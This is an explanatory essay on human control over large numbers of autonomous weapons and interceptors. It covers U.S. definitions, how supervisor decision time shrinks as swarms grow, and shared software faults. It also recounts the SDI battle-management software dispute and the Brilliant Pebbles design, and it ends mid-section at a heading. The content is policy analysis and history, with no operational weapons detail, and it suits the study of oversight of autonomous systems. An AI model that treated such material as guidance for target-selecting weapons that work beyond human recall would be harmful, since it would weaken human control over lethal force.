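# Meaningful human control over large numbers of semi-autonomous weapons and interceptors

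## What human control means when there are many weapons

In the debate over autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" means that a person has the information, time and power to make a real decision about the use of force. The campaigning organisation Article 36 first used the phrase in a 2013 report on British policy, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015). Diplomats at the United Nations took it up a year later and still disagree about exactly what it means.

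In Ukraine, a strike by a single small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander who makes the decision. That count comes from *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper also describes software meant to direct hundreds or thousands of machines at once. If that software works as intended, one person would be responsible for more machines than anyone can watch individually. The same holds for interceptors, the weapons that destroy incoming missiles, aircraft or drones.

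### Three kinds of weapon

The United States classifies these weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning people have "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. This wording dates from January 2023, and in June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

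A homing missile that a fighter pilot fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target. This is true even though the pilot knows about the target only through sensors and computers, may have only seconds to decide, and relies on a computer to steer the missile after launch. A missile that finds its target only after launch is also semi-autonomous, provided the crew fires it so that the chosen target is very probably the only one its seeker can detect.

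Phalanx and Goalkeeper, automatic guns that defend ships against incoming projectiles, fire when their sensors detect something that fits a stored profile, without anyone pressing a button for each target. The crew sets the rules, switches the gun on and watches it, ready to switch it off, so it counts as operator-supervised. Horowitz and Scharre found that at least 30 countries had defensive systems of this sort, which had been in use for decades without much controversy. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) say such a gun has caused little controversy because it covers a limited area, its user is on the spot and notices when circumstances change, and its targets are simple objects in the sky.

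A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it has a target to dive on. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for radar transmitters and destroys them without an operator choosing the particular radar. That arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis. A newer example is the V2U, a Russian drone that reportedly uses artificial intelligence to find, choose and strike targets with no radio link. CSIS is more doubtful, and holds that nobody has yet fielded such end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest.

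Soldiers and scholars often describe the same differences by where the human stands in relation to a decision loop. With a human in the loop, each engagement needs a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system engages and nobody can intervene. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" to operator-supervised, but the same machine can switch between them. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can fly the entire mission itself. In 2023 its chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Such a requirement can change when a unit has more drones than people to approve their targets.

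### What one decision covers

The phrase "a human decided" can truthfully describe very different decisions. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a squad about to enter a building. Control might lie with the senior commander who sets the rules of engagement, the local commander who authorises the mission, or the soldier who has a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. All three make real decisions. The range is wider with machines. A person may approve one shot, approve a salvo, or switch on an air-defence system that picks its own targets throughout a battle until somebody turns it off.

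An advance authorisation is a single human decision that permits many later engagements within set limits on target type, area and time. Nearly all the human control lies in those limits. Some existing weapons require the user to set the limits for each mission, while others offer a few pre-programmed modes. Kayser and Pletsch see an advantage in setting them each time, because it forces the user to think about that mission.

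Under the American directive, an operator who chooses a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, counts as having selected the targets. A model of tank is too broad a group. Just Security applies the definition to a difficult case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may now search the area for single tanks. The formation the commander chose no longer exists, and the drones would have to work out which vehicles had belonged to it. On a strict reading, a weapon that was semi-autonomous at launch has become autonomous on the way.

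In a swarm, the machines share information and divide tasks among themselves, and a person commands them as a group, so adding machines doesn't require adding people. The word is also used loosely for any large number of drones. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, but a typical strike drone there has its own pilot, so each extra drone in the air requires another person.

Swarming also shifts the choice of targets from individual drones to the software that connects them. CSIS therefore wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover both munitions and any software that can select targets and direct weapons against them without a human, whether or not that software runs on board a drone or munition. Otherwise the rules would apply to each drone in the swarm but not to the program that decides what the swarm attacks.

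### How numbers strain control

Suppose one person supervises 100 drones, and each drone finds a candidate target every 10 minutes. The supervisor then has to make one decision every 6 seconds. In general, if each of N drones finds a candidate every T seconds, the supervisor has T/N seconds for each. If a proper look at the sensor picture takes 30 seconds, one person can deal with 20 candidates in the ten minutes, and the other 80 wait or lapse. Five people could just keep up, with no slack.

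The 6 seconds is only an average. If the candidates turn up at random, more than a quarter of the gaps between them are shorter than 2 seconds, and ten drones that pass over the same convoy will raise ten alerts together. Researchers have measured fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise without losing performance. Whatever that number is, giving each person more machines leaves less time for each decision.

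*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a law requiring at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement, because human judgment made in less time should be presumed unreliable in many settings. The supervisor of the 100 drones has six seconds, one more than the minimum. But the delay applies to each engagement separately, so if ten recommendations arrive at once, their five-second delays can run simultaneously, leaving the supervisor half a second for each.

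ARI accepts that a five-second floor would be a disadvantage against an enemy whose weapons engage at machine speed. According to an essay in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, human delays tend to degrade a system's performance severely, especially when the system relies on mass. If so, the forces with the most machines would have the strongest reason to stop waiting for human decisions.

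People who control many weapons have less information about each attack, as well as less time. The crew beside a ship's gun can look at the sky, but someone in charge of 100 scattered drones relies on what software displays and may not know exactly where or when the next attack will take place. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, observes that algorithms increasingly determine which information is visible and which targets come first, before human judgment begins. The commander still has full formal authority, but applies it to a list that software produced.

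Horowitz and Scharre give the extreme example of a person who sits in a room and presses a button each time a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. A human fires every shot, but the control is far from meaningful because the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. A supervisor with 6 seconds, a small picture and the label "launcher" has more meaningful control, though perhaps not much more. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, narrows the difference.

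Large groups can also fail in a way that single weapons cannot. The Department of Defense lists software coding errors, jamming, spoofing and cyber-attack among the causes of weapon failure, and any of these can affect every unit that shares the same code or radio link. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose a drone has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking a bus for a missile launcher (the numbers here are invented). If 100 drones err independently, they will make one mistake on average, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. But if the mistake comes from a flaw in their shared software, triggered in all of them by the light on a particular morning, there is a 1 in 100 chance that all 100 drones make it together. The average is one mistake in both cases, so readers of a test report that gave only the average could not tell them apart.

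Modern software makes such flaws harder to find beforehand. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that developers train these systems instead of programming them, so nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions outside their training. Current proposals would move them from bounded air defence into cities and ground fighting. A swarm can also go wrong without a serious fault in any single unit, as when one drone reports a doubtful target, others treat the report as confirmation, and the group attacks. A supervisor who notices in time may be able to intervene only by stopping all the machines, which during a missile attack means giving up the defence.

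### At the moment of force, or beforehand

Advance authorisation eases time pressure, since a commander can deliberate before launch for as long as the situation allows. But the commander must then judge events that have not happened yet, and experts disagree about whether that can ever be enough for meaningful human control.

Some hold that a person must exercise control at the time of the attack. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, asked that this person be fully aware of the target area, think actively about the target with enough time to deliberate, and be able to break off the attack quickly. The argument is that the law of war places duties on people, who must distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Kayser and Pletsch point out that a person's legal status changes with conduct and context.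 A soldier who was a lawful target at launch may have surrendered by the time the drone arrives. In *Losing the Loop*, written at the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) accept that human judgment can move earlier, into design and policy, as autonomy rises, but they think it then shrinks when it matters most. They consider passive monitoring insufficient and want compulsory human checkpoints when an operation escalates past set thresholds.

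Horowitz and Scharre reply that almost no weapon in history would pass the committee's test. People who used catapults lacked full awareness of the target area and could not call back the stone. Horowitz and Scharre ask instead for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a weapon whose design, testing and trained operators make it controllable. Their view is close to American policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without specifying when that judgment must be made. Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the policy directive in 2012 (Scharre 2023, introduction). An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that a rigid demand for real-time approval could increase civilian deaths and lead to American deaths.

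Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He imagines troops who have heard that a white van poses a threat and then see one. He argues that the cues that would guide a soldier (movement, timing, nearby threats) are either regular enough to build into a model or amount to intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing. If the situation is too strange for a model trained on extensive data, he sees no reason why one tired operator should do better. He thinks people should set doctrine before the fight on how much risk to civilians to accept in order to miss fewer threats. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of approving single strikes.

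Santoro is persuasive about the operator with 6 seconds, but his argument from novelty proves less than he wants. It shows that a human and a machine may understand an unfamiliar situation equally poorly. The sensible course may then be to hold fire, which a machine will do only if its designers gave it a way to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar.

Santoro's scheme also depends on careful testing and on monitoring after deployment, the part of the work he leaves to humans in the field. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's own tenets for responsible AI, and three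 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. This is some evidence of how the Pentagon manages such work, but the sample is small, not all ten projects are weapons, and some were at an early stage.

Large numbers of weapons weaken both human approval at the moment of force and control through design, because approval becomes a formality and a designer's mistake is repeated in every unit. How well either still works depends on how closely the fight resembles the one people planned for. When a missile is closing on a ship at sea, there is little to reinterpret. Drones searching farmland for the remaining tanks of a formation will also meet tractors, refugees and men trying to surrender, and someone has to have decided beforehand what the drones do then.

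## The dispute over Star Wars battle-management software, 1985–1988

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars. Its planners hoped to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with a large fleet of sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit. Such a battle would leave people almost no time to act, so computers would have to run it. In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer advising the programme, resigned because he believed nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software.

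### What the computers had to do

A defender has three chances to stop a long-range missile. The first is the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the missile's engines are burning and it is a large, fragile and very bright target. The missile then releases a vehicle that sends about ten warheads, and possibly decoys, along slightly different paths. These coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Their re-entry into the atmosphere, the last stage, may take only 40 seconds. These figures come from the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of the programme's panel on computing.

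One hit on a missile in its boost phase eliminates all ten of its warheads, but only a weapon that is already close can reach it in time. The panel assumed that an orbiting platform could reach targets within about 2,000 kilometres, a range that covers roughly 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If every Soviet missile rose from one place, only about 2.5 percent of the orbiting weapons could fire at them during the boost phase. A launch area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres would raise the share to about 10 percent. The defence therefore needed many more weapons than it could use at once.

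Battle management is the computing that directs such a fleet. Parnas (1985) listed its tasks in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The software had to warn of an attack and work out where it came from and what it was aimed at. It had to calculate the missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys, divide the targets among sensors and weapons, and control each weapon in detail. After each shot, it had to judge whether the target had been destroyed.

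### Why Parnas resigned

The SDI office had asked Parnas and eight other scientists to serve on the computing panel at $1,000 a day. He attended its first meeting, thought the problem over, and resigned on 28 June with eight short essays attached to his letter. Mohr (1985) reported the resignation two weeks later in the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. Parnas did not oppose weapons research; he still consulted for the Navy and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

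He began with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge under a slightly heavier load bends slightly more, so an engineer can test it at a few loads and predict how it will behave at those in between. Engineers can't predict a program's behavior this way, because a small change in its input can send it down a completely different path. Testing every path is impractical even for small programs. The computer scientist John Shore worked out that testing every sum an eight-digit calculator can do, at one per second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

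Parnas wrote that programmers cope by trial and error. They write a program without expecting it to be right, test it, correct it, and release it once the rate of new errors is low enough for management to accept, and users then find more errors. He thought this method worked tolerably well for most software, but he named six characteristics of the SDI software that would prevent it from working.

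The software would have to recognise and track targets among decoys, and nobody could know the flight characteristics of either for certain before the battle. Fire-control programs rely on assumptions about the enemy's weapons to recognise targets, set the sensor sampling rate and filter out noise. If the designers guessed wrong, or the enemy changed something on the day of the battle, Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors".

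The computers would also form a network with the sensors and weapons, linked by channels that the enemy would be attacking. Nobody could say in advance which parts would still work when the battle began, or a few minutes later. The software would have to be "fail-soft", meaning that it carries on at reduced performance when parts of the system fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only under four conditions:

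- engineers can predict the likely failures from past experience;
- component failures are rare and statistically independent;
- the system has capacity to spare;
- any deadlines are soft, so that missing one does no lasting harm.

He found that none of them held for SDI. There had been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, an attacker would try to destroy many components at once, and a missile missed in the boost phase would soon release ten warheads.

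Above all, nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before using it. When programmers change the software of a military aircraft even slightly, they test it extensively on the ground and then in flights under near-battle conditions, and bugs still appear in combat. Parnas knew of no large software system that had gone into use without realistic testing. A full test of SDI would have required something very like a nuclear attack.

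The battle would also be too short for people to step in. Parnas told Mohr that an attack might last only 30 minutes. In his essay, he foresaw "little possibility of human intervention" in that time and no possibility of repairing the program. The military ordinarily relies heavily on repairing software in the field. The Navy sent programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam technicians left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. Parnas thought that software becomes reliable only through such corrections.

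Missile defence also has hard deadlines. The software must update each track on time, and the number of tracks depends on what the enemy launches. Programmers usually handle hard deadlines by working out the heaviest possible load and building a schedule for it into the program. Here they could not predict the load, the computing power that would survive, or even the worst case. Parnas therefore saw no basis for confidence that the system would keep up.

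Finally, the program would have to connect many kinds of sensors and weapons, most of which would have large programs of their own. Designers had not yet decided what these devices would be, and would keep changing them independently for years after deployment. Software is harder to build when it is larger, has more parts that can change independently, and has more connections between those parts. Parnas expected this to be the largest software project anyone had attempted.

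He concluded from this that the country could never believe "with any confidence" that it had succeeded. This is a narrower claim than saying the software would certainly fail. But a government that could not trust its defense would have to plan as if it had none, and nuclear weapons would remain as threatening as before.

Parnas also did not expect research to make the project feasible. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to rebuild one of their programs with the best academic methods. They expected the job to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished after eight. Mathematical proofs of correctness had covered only small programs, well under 500 lines in the cases he had seen, and a proof shows only that a program matches its specification. He argued that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI. The artificial intelligence programs of the time often copied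 the rules used by human experts, and he doubted that anyone was an expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight.

### The case that it could be done

Commander James Offutt, the SDI office's deputy director for battle management, immediately conceded part of this, telling Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough. He had wanted the panel to find new techniques and was convinced that computer simulation would allow realistic testing.

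John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, denied in his *Statement on SDI* (1985) that any principle of computer science limits how many lines of correct code people can write. He argued that some large projects had failed and others had succeeded, and that success depended on ordinary things such as a clear plan, good management and enough money. In his view, nobody could say what software the system needed until it had a definite design. He suspected that his colleagues were overstating what their expertise showed because they opposed SDI.

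McCarthy was right that there was no theorem, but the position he attacked was the journal *Science*'s summary, in which Parnas charged that "inherent limitations in software reliability" made the goal unattainable. Parnas's essays rest on engineering experience and the particular circumstances of a nuclear war. Unlike a theorem, they would lose much of their force if those circumstances changed.

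McCarthy's working drafts, *Computing for SDI* (1985), argue that many programs already contained parts for emergencies that were too dangerous or expensive to stage, and that engineers had ways of making those parts reliable. They could test the software in simulations harsher than the real environment was likely to be, and use a computer to check proofs that parts of the program were correct. They would have time to improve these techniques while others developed the weapons. McCarthy also noted that the devices that helped Soviet missiles get through would themselves depend on programs that were hard to debug. He added that a defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

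Deterrence sets a lower standard than Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. His goal requires a defence that Americans can rely on, but a defence may deter an attack as long as Soviet planners cannot count on it to fail. Software of unknown quality might be enough for deterrence, though an American president would be as unsure as the Soviet planners whether it would work.

McCarthy's main example was the program that AT&T used to switch telephone calls electronically. According to his drafts, it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had ever tested it from end to end. His figure for its size rose from about 10 million instructions in the July drafts to nearly 50 million lines in the August statement. But AT&T engineers who designed and maintained such systems later wrote to Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network,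 and that new software has about one error per thousand lines despite extensive testing and simulation. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would start with 10,000 errors. Both accounts can be true, because a telephone company can keep its network working well as a whole by rerouting calls around a faulty exchange and repairing it.

### The Eastport design

The panel that Parnas had left took the name Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days that summer, and reported in December. It agreed with him on several points. It assumed that software of this size would contain errors, and it did not expect either artificial intelligence or program verification to solve the problem alone. It judged that the contractors' designs it had seen were infeasible because they needed software that was too sophisticated and that nobody could test adequately. The contractors had designed the sensors and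 weapons first and treated the software as an addition that would make up less than 5 percent of the cost.

The group proposed simplifying the software by organising the defence as a hierarchy, like a military chain of command, instead of having one central program track every object and assign every weapon. A few platforms within several hundred kilometres of one another would form a battle group. They would exchange detailed measurements perhaps every 10 milliseconds, combine them into accurate tracks, and choose their own targets. Higher levels would receive only a summary, about once a second. This works because a platform has no immediate use for details about events beyond the reach of its weapons, and coordination over longer distances can be slower.

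Loose coordination wastes shots, since two platforms may fire at the same missile while another missile gets through. In the group's preliminary simulations, platforms that chose targets from their own sensor data alone needed about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated fleet to destroy the same number of missiles. The group thought this loss worth accepting, because extra weapons cost only money, while excessively complex software might be impossible to produce at any price.

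In return, the designers could learn about the whole from tests of its parts. American planners trusted the country's nuclear missiles even though it had never fired them all at once either. If a missile had hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, they expected about 80 percent to hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. The group wanted battle groups to be independent in the same way. Engineers could test each one separately, including in orbit, where they would feed simulated attacks to the deployed platforms. A damaged or faulty battle group would do only local harm.

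The group held that independent battle groups must not escape human command, and proposed that each should need authorisation to release its weapons. This authorisation could be as hard to obtain for one battle group as for the entire system. Commanders could arm only some of the battle groups, to match the defence to the size of the attack. The software could also show how reliable its warning was. A report of 600 launches, give or take 4, would support a decision to activate the defence, whereas 600 give or take 400 would suggest that the sensors disagreed.

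This would have been an advance authorisation. A person would decide within minutes, from a summary, whether to switch on the defence and how much of it, and the software would then choose the targets. Adding platforms would not change the number of human decisions, and the group thought a larger number of smaller platforms would survive better. It asked whether the fleet should have 400 platforms of 10,000 kilograms each or 40,000 of 100 kilograms each. A few years later, the Brilliant Pebbles plan was to use thousands of small interceptors.

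### Whether independence answers Parnas

Parnas wrote his essays before the Eastport report appeared, but they suggest an answer to it. He had spent years promoting what was already standard advice, to divide a program into parts that people can analyse separately. He wrote that this helped, but that surprises still came from the many conditions that arise when the parts interact. Even without central control, each battle group would depend on guesses about Soviet decoys, face hard deadlines and meet its first real attack without a rehearsal. In a 1987 letter to the magazine *IEEE Computer*, he said that the important test was whether software worked acceptably when its customers first used it, not whether its error rate was low. He thought that software becomes trustworthy only after real use.

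The battle groups would have been only partly independent. The Eastport Study Group kept tight coordination for central command and for combining sensor data within a small area. It also wanted some coordination between groups while the warheads coasted through space, so that no single place would face too many of them at the end of their flight. It admitted that this coordination between groups would be difficult to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulation.

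That coordination can be worth far more than 20 percent. *SDI* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency that advised Congress on technology, gives an example in which 2,000 warheads are falling on 1,000 targets. One warhead is aimed at each of 500 targets, and three at each of the other 500. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it picks warheads at random, about 312 targets survive. If it first protects the 500 targets that face a single warhead, it has 500 interceptors left, enough to save 166 of the others. That saves 666 targets, more than twice as many, but the software has to identify where every warhead is going.

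Even in the boost phase, the 20 percent figure depends on how the platforms choose targets. If 1,000 interceptors simultaneously picked at random among 1,000 missiles, and every shot hit, about 368 missiles would escape because some interceptors would have picked the same target. The Eastport simulations must have used a better method, such as having platforms prefer nearby targets or wait to see the result of earlier shots. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that nobody had made the analysis or its assumptions available. It added that reliably exchanging a small amount of data takes nearly as much design work as exchanging a large amount, so looser coordination might simplify the software less than the panel hoped.

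### The 1988 assessment

The study's advisory panel included people from both sides of the dispute. Among them were Parnas, Charles Seitz of the Eastport group, and Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for the software of Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence. They did not necessarily endorse the result.

The Office of Technology Assessment came closer to Parnas's view. It saw a significant probability, "large enough to take seriously", that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as performance at 10 percent or less of what the designers expected, such as stopping 1,000 warheads instead of 10,000, and admitted that this threshold was arbitrary. The system might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests, and software engineering was improving too slowly to change the outlook much. The office found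 no accepted way to measure how dependable such software is, so it gave no figure for the probability and relied on informed judgment, as Parnas had.

The study based its reasoning partly on a comparison between SDI and large systems that people already trusted. Those systems had been through long use and abuse, worked in predictable surroundings, and could fail without serious consequences. They also had stable requirements and had evolved from predecessors that engineers understood well. The telephone network met all of these conditions, while SDI met none. According to the study, it was too early to tell whether SDI would share two further advantages of the telephone network, a simple design and a disciplined development process. Safeguard was more similar to SDI, but it defended only against warheads near the end of their flight, and its trials at the Kwajalein missile range involved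 only one or two missiles at a time.

SDI would also lack the safeguard of human intervention. According to the study, when software runs something dangerous, such as a nuclear power station or an aircraft's autopilot, the public ultimately trusts the human operator who can take over. A missile defence would leave so little time to take over that people would have to trust the system itself. Congress had by then passed a law on human decisions in missile defence, but the law could not give operators more time to act.

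SDI officials disagreed with the finding on software, saying that the problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They pointed out that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defence system without complete system tests. Frederick Brooks, who wrote a classic book on managing large software projects, told a Senate subcommittee that existing methods were good enough to build what SDI required. Some experienced developers were willing to attempt the software in stages, testing each stage realistically, and to abandon the project if they could not show that the system was trustworthy.

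### What carries over to a swarm

Some of Parnas's premises hold for any large program, including a drone swarm's software. Such a program has too many possible states for anyone to test them all, and it gets harder to build as its parts and connections multiply. These are good reasons to expect errors, but they do not show that people can never trust the program. McCarthy's examples are a fair reply here, since people sensibly rely on many large programs after years of use.

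The pessimism about SDI rests mainly on the premises that its software would be used only once and could not be tested beforehand. Those premises largely do not apply if a unit flies its swarm every week with real aircraft, jamming and mock targets. The programmers can correct the failures they see and test the corrections the following week. If an exercise fails, the unit may lose a few drones. Under Parnas's conditions for reliable software, people could trust such a swarm to a degree that they could not trust SDI.

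Weekly practice helps human supervision much less. It restores the chance to make repairs between battles, but it doesn't slow the battle down. An operator who has six seconds for each decision in an exercise will have no more in combat. The enemy can also still change its vehicles, decoys and jamming. Deadlines depend on the weapon's task. A drone searching for a parked vehicle can often make another pass, but an interceptor usually gets only one attempt at an incoming missile.

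An exercise also puts a lighter load on software than a war does. The Eastport Study Group warned that complex computing systems may seem to work perfectly under light loads, then fail when heavier loads produce unexpected combinations of delays and faults. Flying thirty drones over a training range would reveal little about such failures in a swarm of a thousand. The Office of Technology Assessment found that changes to a complex system eventually introduce errors faster than programmers can remove them. Frequent changes also leave little time to test each version. A swarm that gets new software every week could fly for a year without any version being used for more than a week.

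### Independent units and shared faults

The Eastport argument works best for faults that strike units separately. If battle groups fail independently, a large share of them is very unlikely to fail at once. A group that loses its data to radiation from a nearby nuclear explosion can rebuild it from new sensor readings while the others keep fighting. For this kind of damage, having many units makes the defence as a whole more predictable than any one of them.

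When units run the same program, they share its faults. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that a spare can replace a worn-out part, which fails at a more or less random moment, but a faulty program fails when it receives a particular input in a particular state, and a fresh copy will fail in the same way. Such common-cause failures limit what engineers can infer from testing parts. If one battle group passes a test, identical groups would probably pass too, but a hundred groups that pass the same test have been tested under only one set of conditions. A decoy that nobody thought to include could still defeat them all. The comparison with offensive missiles fails on this point because a missile flies to a fixed point chosen in advance, while a battle group has to interpret whatever the enemy sends.

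The Eastport Study Group recommended that different companies build different groups, with their own hardware and software, so that a flaw in one was unlikely to recur in another. It also suggested having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on the answer. But it advised more research into whether programmers who work apart still make the same mistakes, which would weaken the case for this method. This can happen when all the teams work from one specification. If it describes the enemy's decoys wrongly, the teams can write quite different programs that all misidentify the decoys.

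Software diversity can also cause failures. The space shuttle carried four computers running identical software and a fifth running a different program as a backup. In April 1981, the fifth computer could not synchronise with the others, and NASA called off the first shuttle launch about 20 minutes before lift-off. The shuttle flew two days later.

Regular exercises would expose many of the faults that a swarm's units share, provided that training includes the conditions that trigger them. The enemy chooses some of those conditions. If it finds a decoy or signal that defeats one unit, the same trick will probably work on every unit with the same software, and the enemy has good reason to save it for a large attack.

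## Brilliant Pebbles: thousands of self-guided interceptors in orbit

Brilliant Pebbles was an American plan to put thousands of small interceptors into orbit, where each would use its own sensors and computer to find a ballistic missile and ram it. It grew out of the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1987, became the programme's main space weapon by 1990, and ended in 1993 before any interceptor had reached orbit. The Eastport panel had wanted many platforms that could fight independently. Brilliant Pebbles took this further by putting only one interceptor on each platform.

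### From BAMBI to Smart Rocks

The idea dates from 1960, when engineers on Project Defender, a Pentagon survey of missile-defence technology, studied how to stop a missile in its boost phase. They had assumed that an interceptor would miss by 100 or 200 feet and so would need a nuclear warhead. But in computer simulations, 50-pound heat-seeking interceptors missed by only a foot or two, which suggested that they could destroy a missile by hitting it. At the speeds involved, a one-pound object releases as much energy in a collision as six pounds of TNT. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004), by the Pentagon's missile-defence historian, quotes a Defender paper which noted that only a small fraction of the interceptors could attack at any given moment, a drawback the Eastport panel later calculated. According to the paper, the defence would be expected to need many thousands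 of interceptors.

In 1961 the Air Force set up a programme on this principle, called Ballistic Missile Boost Intercept, or BAMBI. It competed with the Army's ground-based Nike interceptors, according to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a 2026 report by Stein, Lewis and Lair for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank.

The SDI programme revived the idea. The plan that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger approved in September 1987 included several hundred large satellites, known as garages, which would each hold about ten homing interceptors until an attack began. Interceptors of that generation were nicknamed "smart rocks". The garages were expensive, and by April 1988 the estimated cost of the first phase of the defence had risen from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion. They were also vulnerable, since one Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy a garage and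 everything in it. To save money, the SDI office moved most of the sensors and fire-control computers to 18 tracking satellites, but the defence then depended on those satellites, which Lieutenant General George Monahan, who took over the programme in 1989, called "fat, juicy targets".

Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, proposed to do without the garages. He thought that a working interceptor could weigh as little as 1.5 to 2.5 kilograms, and that mass production could bring its price down to $100,000 because much of the technology was only slightly ahead of that in video camcorders and scientific workstations. He introduced the name Brilliant Pebbles at a conference in March 1988. He said that the whole defence would consist of the pebbles "and nothing else", and that each would have good enough sensors and computers to do its job with "no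 external supervision or coaching".

### How a pebble was to work

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990) describes the design. Each interceptor, or pebble, would wait in orbit inside a "life jacket", a housing that would supply power, cool the infrared sensor, keep the pebble pointing the right way, handle communications and give some protection against attack. The pebble would have its own sensors, computer, navigation equipment and rocket engines.

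*Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), as the congressional watchdog was then called, says the pebbles would circle in several staggered rings about 400 kilometres up, moving at about five miles per second. When a missile rose, a pebble would detect it and track it for several seconds to predict its course. Longer tracking gave a better prediction but left less time to reach the target. The pebble also had to work out what kind of missile it was, where it had come from and where it was going. If there were many missiles, it needed to give each one a unique label to avoid confusing them, a problem the contractors had not yet solved. It would then settle with its neighbours which of them should attack. The chosen pebble, which carried no explosives, would shed its life jacket and fly into the missile's path.

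Destroying one pebble would remove only one shot from the defence, and there was no garage or central battle computer whose loss would disable the rest. Wood had proposed pebbles and "nothing else", but in late 1989 a study for the SDI office concluded that they could not supply all the data that separate launch-warning satellites would provide. It recommended keeping those satellites and a third of the planned tracking satellites.

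### What people would decide

Wood described a battle in which people had no part, but in later programme documents they made one decision, which was whether to authorise the pebbles to intercept. An SDI office fact sheet from April 1991 stated that a pebble could detect a launch, decide whether to engage and destroy the target by itself once it had "intercept authority from man-in-the-loop". GAO likewise wrote that the pebbles could select their targets "once enabled by human command". A 1987 law had already required a human decision before such a defence could fire.

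US Space Command was to operate the defence under guidance from the president and the secretary of defense (the National Command Authority). In 1990 the SDI office was building a trial command centre to study the decisions people would make there. These included confirming that an attack was real, assessing it, choosing a course of action and controlling the weapons. The authority to fire would then go by radio from the ground to whichever pebble was in position to receive it. That pebble would pass it to its neighbours, which would do the same until the entire constellation had it. The SDI office expected this to take a few seconds. In its simulations, the defence stopped fewer missiles the longer the authority took to arrive.

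From then on, each pebble would autonomously identify hostile missiles, select one to attack and determine when to leave its orbit. GAO noted that people on the ground could assign the targets instead, but the 1991 fact sheet had the pebbles do it.

Despite the fact sheet's wording, a person would have authorised the pebbles in advance rather than approving each engagement. Once authorised, a pebble would have been an autonomous weapon. The GAO report mentions no limits on area, duration or type of missile, but its subject was effectiveness, and commanders might have added such limits later.

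GAO also describes no procedure for withdrawing the authority. The same relay could presumably have carried an order to stop, which would have reached pebbles still in their life jackets within seconds. But in the 1990 design, the life jacket handled communications, and the pebble shed it at the start of an engagement. Unless the pebble had a second radio, nobody could have called it back during its flight, which might have lasted one to three minutes.

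### Why the plan needed so many

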